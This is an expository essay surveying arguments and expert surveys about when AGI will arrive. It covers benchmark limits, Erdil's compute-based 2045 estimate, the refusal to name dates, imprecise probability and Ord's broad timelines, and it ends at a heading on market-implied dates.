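Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training data and need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. AI systems now routinely write and run code to solve problems, which Marcus regards as a step toward that combination. If he is right about that, developers have already started to add the symbolic part he thought was missing.

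### Whether scale or research would fill the gap

People who expect AGI soon reply that larger models have acquired abilities that critics had said were missing. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed asking machines what "it" refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Answering seems to take everyday knowledge of objects. By about 2020, language models were getting roughly 90% of such questions right, although nobody had programmed that knowledge into them.

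The example is less conclusive than it sounds, because researchers found that models could answer some of the questions from associations between words. A model can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Still, today's models handle ordinary language far better than Levesque's critics of machine understanding would have expected from text prediction, and shortcuts probably don't explain all of that.

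The other reply is that something is missing, but AI companies would search for it if scaling stopped working. They concentrate on scale now because it has been working. If it stopped, they would all turn to finding a new method at about the same time, with thousands of researchers and enormous computing power. The field has never searched for one with anything like those resources.

If general AI requires an ability that current systems lack, nobody knows how long researchers would take to work out how to build it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, and ChatGPT followed about five years later, in late 2022. Companies would exploit a comparable discovery faster now because they already have the data centres, but those five years exclude the time it took to make the discovery. Nobody can predict from trends when someone will have a new idea, so a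 forecaster who believes an ability is missing should have a wide distribution as well as a later median.

Researchers don't necessarily treat the need for a breakthrough as a reason for a late date. The news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research, between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. In the same poll, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. These three groups total 66%, so at least 18% of respondents must believe both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or is at most five years away. The poll is too small to establish what the field thinks.

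### Why test scores may overstate ability at work

Benchmark designers need tasks that they can state completely and a computer can grade, which excludes much ordinary work. An employee told to "sort out the problem with the Leeds account" must first find out what the problem is, whom to ask, what the client was promised last year and what would count as sorting it out. A benchmark task supplies this information in the instructions to make the grading fair.

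Developers also find it easiest to train models on tasks that a computer can grade, since reinforcement learning needs a reliable signal of success. Because training and testing favour the same kind of work, scores can rise quickly while models improve more slowly at everything else. Redwood Research estimates that horizons are about 20 times as long on easily verified software tasks as on METR's, which suggests that this effect is large even within programming.

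Small errors matter more in a job than in a test. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. It can recover if it notices the mistake, but many mistakes at work are discovered weeks later, after someone else has relied on the faulty work.

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, objects to extrapolating benchmark trends because no benchmark captures the ability to automate remote work. He thinks most people who extrapolate are really following an impression of how intelligent or impressive AI has become, and nobody knows how impressive a system must be before it can do most remote jobs. The share of American income that goes to labour would be a more direct measure of automation, but extending its trend would put full automation a century or more away. He doesn't believe that date either, but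 uses it to argue that the answer depends almost entirely on which trend a forecaster extends.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel seems to agree that AI will do well on benchmarks long before it can do people's jobs. In the same survey that produced the 2050 median for AGI, the institute asked when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. So the typical expert expects two decades between AI that can reliably do a day's programming and AI that meets the institute's definition of AGI.

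The forecast for eight-hour tasks already looks too late. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings, or less than six months if the horizon doubles every four months and less than ten if it doubles every seven. But someone who thinks benchmark scores are weak evidence about real jobs could be wrong about the benchmark date by three years and still see no reason to change their date for AGI.

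The two sides may disagree mainly about what AI benchmark scores will lead to. When Epoch AI compared forecasts of AI progress in 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Both groups had a similar grasp of where the scores were going.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American adults and Anthropic employees, found a similar gap between what people expect of AI in impressive feats and in everyday work. 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of American workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by then. Among Anthropic's staff, 91% expect AI to be capable of such a discovery, and over half expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their job.

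Part of the difference must come from the jobs themselves, since a nurse or an electrician does a lot of work that no chatbot can do. People may also underestimate how replaceable they are. Even so, workers know about the parts of their jobs that never appear in a task description, and Anthropic's employees mostly do the kind of work at which AI is best. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff say that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of American adults. (Anthropic published the survey.)

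The gap between tests and jobs is a strong reason to discount any date that comes directly from a benchmark, but it doesn't provide an alternative date. Suppose AI can do a real task only once it can complete benchmark tasks 50 times as long. If that ratio stays fixed, exponential growth in task length will make up for it in under six doublings. The gap supports a delay of decades only if AI is also improving much more slowly at real work than on benchmarks.

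### Why a capable technology can spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) summarises their view as the possibility that AI's effects will be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and will come slowly enough for societies to adapt without large disruptions. They call AI "normal" but still consider it important, comparing it with electricity.

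Their argument depends on separating four processes that people tend to treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use them, and organisations then change how they work to take full advantage. A better model directly speeds up the early steps but does much less to speed up the last, which took decades when factories electrified.

A hospital that buys a system for diagnosing scans has to test it on its own patients, decide who is liable for a missed tumour, train its staff and change the order in which they see each scan. Some failures will appear only in use, and the hospital can't deliberately cause thousands of them in a weekend, as a software company might. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these limits to be tightest where mistakes are most dangerous, which includes much of the work that AI would have to take over to transform an economy.

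AI could help with its own adoption in ways an electric motor could not. If a system can use the same computer, email account and documents as a human employee, a firm could give it a vacant job without rebuilding anything. The system could also write the training material and redesign the workflow. This weakens the objection about reorganisation more than the one about liability, because a hospital's insurer will still want evidence that takes time to collect.

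When AI Impacts first surveyed AI researchers in 2016, they expected a considerable delay between machines outperforming people at every task and a dramatic increase in global technological progress. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent gave a 20% chance of that increase coming within two years and an 80% chance of it coming within thirty. This delay would add to the time needed to build such machines.

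Sacher and colleagues studied whether people disagree mainly about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI will do to the economy. Among both American workers and Anthropic staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was very similar in the two groups. The groups therefore differ mostly about capability. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about economic effects, so somebody could accept all of it and still expect an AI system to match top human experts in 2028.

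AI companies are an exception to slow diffusion because they can use a new model in their own research as soon as it is trained. If AI greatly speeds up that research, its capabilities could improve quickly while hospitals are still negotiating with their insurers. Erdil's later date largely depends on whether AI can do this with little help from the wider economy.

### How Ege Erdil gets to 2045

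In April 2025, Erdil wrote that his median estimate for the full automation of remote work was roughly 2045, and he gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten years. He is a former Epoch AI researcher who co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, he thinks AI will eventually cause explosive economic growth.

Erdil starts from revenue, reasoning that AI which does all remote work should earn about as much as the people who do it now. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, which comes to about $7.4 trillion a year. America produces around a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion worldwide. He lowers this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

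Buyers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024. Annual spending would have to double between seven and eight times to reach $20 trillion, which would take seven or eight years at one doubling a year. However, Nvidia's annualised revenue had been growing by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter since early 2023, and at that pace it would take some 250 years to reach $20 trillion. Erdil rejects that as far too pessimistic and chooses a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with every doubling. If the first doubling takes one year, the second takes 1.4 years, the seventh takes about 8.5, and all seven take about 26 years in total.

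He cites the internet as a precedent for a slowdown. Worldwide revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average during the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Growth then slowed by a factor of ten, and revenue has doubled at most twice since 2000, after adjusting for inflation. The precedent also shows that a slowdown can take a decade to arrive. AI companies' sales haven't slowed yet. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026.

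Erdil also disputes the idea that AI will soon improve itself so quickly that these trends become irrelevant. Besides good ideas, researchers need computing power to run experiments, and many improvements work only at large scale, so small experiments can't reveal them. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips would soon have to wait for computing time. He also thinks a researcher's job is about as messy as other remote jobs, and so not much easier to automate. He gave a 10% chance that, at some point in the following decade, AI's algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled.

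He admits that these arguments "are not very strong". METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That is well short of tenfold, so it doesn't contradict his arguments, but it counts somewhat against his expectation that AI would have to automate much of the economy before progress accelerated substantially.

Erdil also expects that running an AI worker will eventually take at least as much computation as the human brain does. His argument rests on Moravec's paradox, which says that many tasks are easy for computers but hard for people, and the reverse. He attributes this to evolution, which shaped the brain for some tasks and not for others. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation and, in his estimate, less than ten times faster at agentic tasks such as online research. He expects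 this advantage to shrink further as AI takes on work that the brain does well.

On that assumption, AI needs about as much computing power as all human brains combined. Erdil estimates that one brain performs 10^15 operations per second, which gives roughly 10^25 for everyone. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10^21, equivalent to four million brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate, spending $10 trillion a year would buy 10^26 operations per second by 2045.

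The estimate for a single brain could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. On a steady path from 4 × 10^21 to 10^26 over 20 years, a factor of ten moves the date by about four and a half years, so this uncertainty alone could put Erdil's date around 2040 or 2050. He recognises that AI workers would have advantages too, since a company can train one model and run millions of copies, and would use them to replace the most productive people first. He argued in 2025 that these advantages already existed, yet revenue was only about $10,000 a year for each high-end chip, close to the world's average output per person.

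Critics object that Erdil leaves out AI that is much faster and cleverer than any human. If the most intelligent person were only as able as today's average person, and everybody thought 50 times more slowly, technology would surely advance more slowly than it does now. By the same reasoning, AI as far above us as we are above those people might need much less time and computing power than Erdil expects.

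### What the panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its experts and superforecasters between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Both groups gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the median forecast was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. On the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Those chances fall to about 20% and 60% when the possibility of no AGI this century is included.

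The same panel thinks AI will probably have a large impact by 2040. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that the impact would be comparable to electricity's and another 35% chance that it would be larger, with 24% for a technology on the scale of agriculture and 11% for a change comparable to the rise of humans. The chance of an impact larger than electricity's is therefore higher than the panel's implied chance of AGI by then. This comparison is rough because it mixes averages with medians, but many of these experts must think that AI can transform society without meeting the institute's demanding definition.

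The panel's vote will settle the AGI question, so some respondents may have given the date when they expect AGI, while others gave the date when they expect their colleagues to agree that it has arrived. An earlier question similarly asked what fellow panellists would say, and the institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, after readers criticised how it had reported that question.

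AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has the longest series of forecasts from AI researchers, including the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. The project's *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the number of respondents in each round.

| When researchers answered | Respondents | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
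| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the forecast wait for general AI shrank from 45 years to 18 in about eight years. The forecast date moved only two years earlier between 2016 and the summer of 2022, then 17 years earlier by December 2024. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is a likely reason for the larger shift. The forecast for the automation of every occupation also moved earlier, from 2116 to 2098, but a strange gap remains between the two forecasts.

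AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, about 21 months after the respondents answered. They had not seen Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first model in METR's table with a one-hour horizon, or any later model, so quoting 2042 as what researchers think now would be a mistake.

Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied, down from 15% the year before. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the organisers paid respondents and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views about AI risk would be no more likely than others to take part. In 2023, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were less likely to respond and tended to expect human-level AI earlier, which would make the survey's date slightly too late. Portfolio adds that the survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at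 the venues AI Impacts uses to compile its list. Sarma and colleagues warn that the date could instead be too early, because people who choose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about it. AI Impacts recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

Individual forecasters have moved in the same direction as the surveys. In *AI Timelines*, from 2023, Erdil's median forecast for AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs was 40 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Kokotajlo's was 4. Less than two years later, Erdil expected remote work to be fully automated in about 20 years. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that his median for American economic growth above 5% a year is later, between 2055 and 2060.

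Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, observed in 2025 that "long" timelines had become short. People who argued against imminent AGI used to mean that it was many decades away, if it was possible at all, but now they may mean ten or twenty years. Erdil describes his own views as relatively bearish and points out that most people would still consider them aggressive. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who thinks the timeline might be more than a hundred years.

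## The case for refusing to name a date

Ford (2018), in *Architects of Intelligence*, asked 23 prominent people in AI to name the year by which AGI, or "human-level AI", would be at least 50% likely to exist. Five declined to guess, although he tried hard to persuade them. Most of the 18 who answered asked to give their guesses anonymously. The two who went on the record gave the earliest and latest dates. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist at Google, said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks said 2200.

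The signed forecasts showed only the two ends of a 171-year range, not where most of the guesses fell. The list that Packt, the book's publisher, put online begins with 2029, 2036 and 2038, so at least two other people expected AGI within twenty years. Many of the reluctant interviewees told Ford that the path was highly uncertain, with an unknown number of hurdles. Kurzweil rejected what he called "engineer's pessimism". According to Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence*, he thought his colleagues expected linear progress when it would be exponential.

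*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a conference panel on which most of the famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, while two stayed quiet. From the audience, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. That should have been a much easier question than when AGI would arrive.

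After a silence, two panellists hesitantly gave examples. One was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and the other was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, Levesque's puzzles about what "it" refers to. The best systems then scored between 50% and 60%. A few months later the top score jumped to about 70%, and by around 2020 language models had reached roughly 90%. The panellist who chose the schemas was probably right that 80% or 90% was more than two years away, but not by much.

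Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's confidence about the distant future didn't come from any model of how AI progresses, because someone who knows what will be impossible in ten years should find it easy to say what will be impossible in two. He was mainly criticising people who say AGI is far away, but he thought most claims that it is near had no model behind them either.

### Dating an invention that nobody knows how to build

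The simplest argument for not naming a date is that there is no method for predicting when something will be invented before anyone knows how it will work. *Against AGI Timelines* supports this argument with examples from the history of technology, including spaceflight. Early rocket engineers made some accurate predictions, but they also designed many spacecraft that nobody has ever built. According to the essay, the arguments for late dates are just as weak as the arguments for early ones.

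Yudkowsky cites people who misjudged the timing of their own breakthroughs. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but the two of them flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one.

Wright and Fermi were among the best-informed people in the world on their subjects. Yudkowsky's explanation is that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two. The people closest to a solution determine when it arrives, but everyone else judges the timing by their own knowledge. Researchers also tend to judge a problem's difficulty by the tools they have now. When Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how old a neural-network result had to be before one graduate could reproduce it in a week, the most common answer was five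 years.

These anecdotes show that an expert can miss an invention that is nearly here, but not how often this happens. We remember Wright's remark only because he was so wrong, and plenty of people must have said that something was fifty years away and been about right. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says people at the time had no way to tell whether an invention was near or decades away.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that someone can keep giving the same forecast until the last moment without making a mistake. If you roll a 20-sided die until you get a 1, the expected number of rolls remaining is 20 before every roll, including the one that succeeds. The forecast never changes, yet it is correct, because each roll has a 5% chance of success. So the lack of warning before an invention doesn't prove that nobody could have given it a sensible probability. For AGI, however, nobody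 knows what that probability is.

One reader of *Against AGI Timelines* thought it had the wrong title, because it makes a solid case against certainty but not against attempting a forecast or spreading probability over many years. Another said that someone who gives AGI an 80% chance within ten years isn't necessarily overconfident, because there is no default forecast that people need special reasons to depart from. This seems right. The lack of a forecasting method doesn't make a late date any more likely than an early one, yet people who refuse to forecast often behave as though AGI were decades away.

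Readers also questioned the comparison with spaceflight. People knew at the time that many of the unbuilt spacecraft would have been ruinously expensive, with no prospect of a return. AI companies already have working products, customers and enormous budgets. They also have years of data on how their systems are improving, which Wright and Fermi mostly lacked.

A measurement helps predict when something will be invented only if it bears on what is still missing. Forecasters have tried to get around this by estimating how much computing power AGI would need and when companies will be able to afford it. The blogger Scott Alexander discusses this approach in a passage reproduced on a fan wiki as *Moore's Law*. One defence of the approach is that new ideas only reduce the computing power needed to do things that are already possible in principle. For example, a program with an absurd amount of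 computing power could play perfect Go by searching through every possible game, so a clever Go program just does the same thing more efficiently.

Alexander then has an imaginary Victorian scientist apply the same reasoning to space travel. The scientist argues that a spaceship is just a more efficient ship, since you could always reach space by standing a ship on its end and climbing it. This is true in a sense, but the scientist could not have used records of Victorian shipbuilding to predict when rockets would arrive. How far the comparison applies to AGI depends on whether today's methods are more like an early rocket or a very large ship. Severini (2025) argues that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are largely philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change. People with such disagreements could look at all the same measurements and still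 disagree sharply.

### Uncertainty without a probability

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. An insurer with records of thousands of similar houses knows roughly how many will burn down, though not which ones. Many business decisions are too unusual to estimate this way, and Knight thought that profit was largely the reward for making them well. There has never been an AGI, so there are no similar cases from which to calculate a frequency.

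John Maynard Keynes published his *Treatise on Probability* in the same year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes him as denying that we can attach a number to the probability of every argument. In 1937 he wrote that "we simply do not know" about matters such as the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention.

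Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, replied in 1926 that people's beliefs show in what they are willing to do. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently developed a similar view. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2035. If you would be equally happy to buy or sell it for 40 cents, your probability is 40%. Someone who says they have no idea will still find some prices attractive and others ridiculous.

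De Finetti added that a person whose prices break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that together are certain to lose money, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Suppose you would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2035, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. You would spend $1.20 on the pair and get $1 back whatever happened.

Ordinary decisions can also imply a forecast about AGI. Suppose a firm can spend $2 million on a training programme that will bring in $5 million, unless AGI arrives within five years and makes it worthless. On average, the programme is worth the money only if the chance of AGI arriving in that time is below 60%. A manager who approves it while refusing to discuss AGI is acting as though the chance were below 60%, perhaps without thinking about it.

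However, this decision reveals only a limit on how likely the manager thought the outcome was. The manager might have thought the chance was 5% or 55%, or might never have formed a view more exact than "probably not". De Finetti also assumes that everyone has a single price at which they would either buy or sell the ticket. Someone might buy it for less than 20 cents and sell it for more than 70, but not want to trade at any price in between.

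Imprecise probability allows for this gap by representing a person's beliefs with a set of probabilities instead of one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Imprecise Probabilities*, Seamus Bradley compares the set to a committee whose members each have an exact probability. If the members' probabilities for AGI by 2035 range from 20% to 70%, the person believes only that the chance is between 20% and 70%.

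Isaac Levi, in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, distinguishes having no exact probability from having one that hasn't been measured precisely. I might have an exact probability that I haven't worked out carefully, just as I have an exact height that I haven't measured to the millimetre. Ramsey and de Finetti could accept that. Levi claims, more radically, that a reasonable person may have no exact probability to measure.

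The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose somebody with the 20–70% range is offered two bets, one straight after the other. The first loses $10 if AGI arrives by 2035 and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if AGI arrives by 2035 and loses $10 if it doesn't. With p as the probability of arrival, their average returns in dollars are:

first bet = 15 − 25p

second bet = 25p − 10

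The first bet is worth taking if p is below 60% and the second if p is above 40%, so anyone with an exact probability will take at least one of them. If someone's range runs from 20% to 70%, at least one committee member objects to each bet, so they may turn both down. But the two bets together pay $5 whatever happens, so turning both down looks irrational.

The obvious reply is that people should consider both bets together. Elga answers that once the first bet is over, someone who cares only about money shouldn't let it decide whether they take the second. Philosophers still disagree about who is right. Chandler, writing about Elga's objection, notes that imprecise models have still become more influential in statistics, engineering and economics. In his doctoral thesis, Bradley criticises the Dutch book argument and other arguments for exact probabilities, and points out that engineers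 have to design flood defences without knowing the future distribution of floods.

For AGI, a range of probabilities seems more honest than either silence or a single number such as 43%. Using ranges also makes complete refusal hard to defend. A person who truly had nothing to say about AGI by 2035 would need a range from 0% to 100%, which can be impossible to narrow. If the range includes every starting view, however resistant to evidence, some will still be close to 0% and others close to 100% after any amount of evidence. Elkin thinks imprecise probability handles complete ignorance and disagreement between equals well, but concedes that it has shortcomings when people start with imprecise beliefs and have to learn from experience. Almost everyone who declines to give a date for AGI does update on news about AI, so their ignorance can't be complete.

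### Whether the term is too vague to forecast

Some people refuse to name a date for AGI because they think the term is too vague to support one. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the emphasis on AGI makes it harder for AI researchers to justify the goals they choose.

Competing definitions of AGI do move the forecast date, but a forecaster can usually deal with the vagueness by saying which milestone they mean. Differing definitions can't explain most of the disagreement, since Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil were far apart in 2023 even when they forecast the same milestone. Vagueness also can't explain the silence on Yudkowsky's panel, because his question wasn't about AGI and the panellists could have named any task they liked.

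Precise definitions also have drawbacks, as Toby Ord found when readers on the Effective Altruism Forum discussed Forethought's essay. One reader complained that Ord's milestones, such as AI that could take over from humanity or that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, were about as vague as AGI and might happen at very different times. Ord agreed, but said he knew of no crisp definition that would serve his purpose. He wants to know the date by which people must have worked out how to make AI safe. If he forecast the automation of 99% of remote jobs instead, he would have to work out how that date related to the safety deadline. He might also spend much of his effort on the last 1% of jobs, some of which people may keep for reasons of legal responsibility.

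Because "AGI" is a vague term, forecasters have good reason not to answer "When will AGI arrive?" with just a year, but vagueness doesn't justify refusing a questioner who is willing to say what they want to know.

### How listeners hear a year

A forecaster may keep a reasonable view private because they expect people to misunderstand it. Ord writes that academics may hope people will read a named year as a median, but most people read it as the moment when they can "start complaining the predicted event hasn't happened yet".

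He expects this to happen to *AI 2027*. One co-author explained in the same forum discussion that the draft was nearly finished when Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028, and that changing the date would have been a lot of work. Another reader thought the group should have chosen a later year anyway, because once 2027 has passed, the public will remember only that the forecasters were wrong. A third replied that it is prudent to warn people if they could be in danger much sooner than they expect, even if the early date is less likely than not.

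Instead of a single year, one reader proposed giving the dates by which arrival is 25%, 50% and 75% likely, since American students and their parents already cope with admissions scores presented as a range. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. This is easy to understand, but it depends on who counts as a leading forecaster. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel said 2050.

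Giving a number can also distort expert opinion. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* expresses discomfort with giving probabilities, partly because they contribute to information cascades, in which people adopt one another's opinions until a view that began with a few people looks like a consensus. When a forecaster adopts a colleague's date, a count of forecasts includes that date twice, even though the second forecast adds no evidence.

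These are better reasons to explain a forecast carefully than to withhold it, because people will assume something about the date whether or not anyone gives them one. Ord worries that government ministers who hear that experts are uncertain will choose whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal because it probably won't. Scientists usually stay silent until their evidence meets a conventional standard, but Ord thinks this is the wrong standard when the stakes are so high and policymakers need whatever partial evidence exists.

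### What a forecaster stands to lose

The best evidence that reputation matters comes from Ford's survey, in which most of the people who gave a year didn't want their names beside it. Lacking a method can't explain their reluctance, because they had already made a guess. But they may not all have feared embarrassment. Some may have worried about how an employer would react, or thought that their name would give a casual guess too much authority.

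There is less evidence about the five who gave no guess. Ford writes only that many of the reluctant interviewees said the path was too uncertain. That may have been their real reason, but Yudkowsky thinks researchers on panels often say what will sound sensible to their colleagues, and he explains this with an experiment from 1968. Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time.

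The experiment shows that people will ignore a possible danger when those around them seem calm. Yudkowsky infers that AI researchers do the same with AGI. His own panel doesn't show whether he is right, because its members would have hesitated whether they feared being proved wrong within two years or didn't know the answer.

Forecasters are right to think that somebody may hold a prediction against them, even apart from the penalties others have suffered for missed dates. A reader of *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* saved a copy in an internet archive so that, if the prediction fails, there will be evidence that serious people made such claims. That is fair, and more people should probably do it, but a cautious researcher who noticed would have one more reason to stay quiet.

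A university researcher gains little from naming a year, but the head of an AI company can attract investors by doing so. A reader of *The case for AGI by 2030* compared listening to such people about AGI with listening to the heads of tobacco companies about the safety of tobacco. The public may not gain much from a more exact date either. *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* argues that the most useful step was to persuade people that AGI this century is a serious possibility, and that much of this work is already done.

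If cautious people stay silent while people with strong convictions or something to sell speak up, public forecasts will be more extreme than private ones. Ford's two signed dates fit this pattern, although two people are far too few to establish it. Surveys that don't attribute individual answers avoid some of this problem, which is a reason to give them more weight than quotations from famous people.

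### A wide distribution as an answer

Ord agrees with much of the case for refusing to name a date, but thinks people should publish their uncertainty instead of keeping quiet. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, he forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, using a demanding definition of the term. His median is 2038, his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, and he gives about a one-in-five chance of arrival within five years.

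He argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. If two equally capable experts disagree, each will turn out to be closer to the truth about half the time, so neither should largely dismiss the other's view. Most forecasters' own distributions are also wide. When Epoch AI collected leading forecasts in 2023, every one had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. One reader noted that Kokotajlo's interval for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, had run from 2027 to 2195.

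Ord says that people could do a lot worse than combine the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil into a single distribution. This averages the three opinions instead of reporting their range, as an imprecise probability would. The average is easier to use in a decision, but it hides how much the forecasters disagree. A 50% chance could mean that all three said 50%, or that they said 10%, 50% and 90%.

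Not everyone accepts that disagreement should move them so far. One reader gave AI a 50% chance of fully automating AI research within five years, and said that considering other experts' views changed this little. He also tries to publish something close to his own view, so that people who rely on his numbers aren't just hearing other people's opinions again. Ord's own argument depends on experts who reached their forecasts fairly independently. If they all followed his advice and widened their distributions to include one another's views, the next person to collect forecasts would find much less disagreement and learn less from it.

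Robert Wiblin interviewed Ord for the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2026 (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Wiblin 2026). Ord still had a median of 2038. But according to Wiblin's summary, he also said "we don't know" and that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months, which sounds a lot like a refusal to forecast. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reportedly said in the late 1970s that human-level AI might take anywhere from four to 400 years. He attached no probabilities to the range, so almost nothing could count against it.

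Ord's forecast says considerably more. His percentages imply a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that the milestone arrives, given that it has not arrived already. If the chance that it still hasn't arrived falls from S₁ to S₂ over n years, the average yearly rate is:

hazard rate = 1 − (S₂ / S₁)^(1/n)

| Period, counting from March 2026 | Chance of arrival in the period | Average hazard rate |
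|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2029 | 10% | 3.5% a year |
| 2029 to 2031 | 10% | 6% a year |
| 2031 to 2038 | 30% | 6.5% a year |
| 2038 to 2126 | 40% | 2% a year |
| After 2126 | 10% | Not stated |

Someone who had no idea when transformative AI would arrive would have little reason to think it more likely to arrive in 2035 than in 2065, assuming in each case that it hadn't already arrived. Ord's numbers imply that it is about three times as likely in 2035. This is a definite claim, which would make sense if the current surge in spending and research will either produce transformative AI fairly soon or run out, but a person could reasonably reject it.

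Ord's median, like Kokotajlo's, should also move later if he learns nothing except that the milestone hasn't arrived. By March 2031, it should be the date by which he originally gave the milestone a 60% chance of arriving, which must fall somewhere in the 2040s. If he still says 2038 in 2031, he should be able to point to evidence that made him expect faster progress. If he always says "about twelve years", regardless of what happens, he is in effect refusing to name a date.

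Ord's distribution gives every date some probability, so no single arrival date could prove it wrong, but people can still compare it with a rival forecast. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Ord's distribution gives his own milestone less than a 10% chance by then.

Suppose both forecasts concern the same milestone. If it arrives before 2028, the project's forecasters will have given that outcome at least 3.5 to 6.5 times as much probability as Ord did, which would be fairly strong evidence against him. If it doesn't, Ord will have given that outcome at least 1.4 to 2.6 times as much probability as they did, which would be only mild evidence for him. In practice the comparison will be less exact, because Ord's threshold, a doubling of the rate of technological progress,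 is higher, and AI could pass the experts' test some time before reaching it.

Evidence that Ord's date is too early would take much longer to appear. He leaves a 10% chance that transformative AI takes more than a century, so its absence in 2060 would not greatly surprise him. His forecast therefore commits him to a view of the next dozen years but comes close to refusing to name a date in the rest of the century. He could make it easier to test by adding short-range predictions, including what he is confident AI won't do in the next two years, the question that silenced Yudkowsky's panel. If AI then did several of those things, people would have reason to doubt his 2038 median long before 2038.

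## What financial markets imply about the date

Anyone who lends money to the American government for thirty years has to decide whether the interest rate is high enough. That decision implies a view of what the world will be like in the 2050s, even though the lender may never have thought about AGI. In August 2026, lenders were accepting about 3% a year after inflation. According to standard economic models, they would have wanted much more if they had been confident that AI would soon make everybody rich or kill everybody.

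### Why the prospect of AGI should raise interest rates

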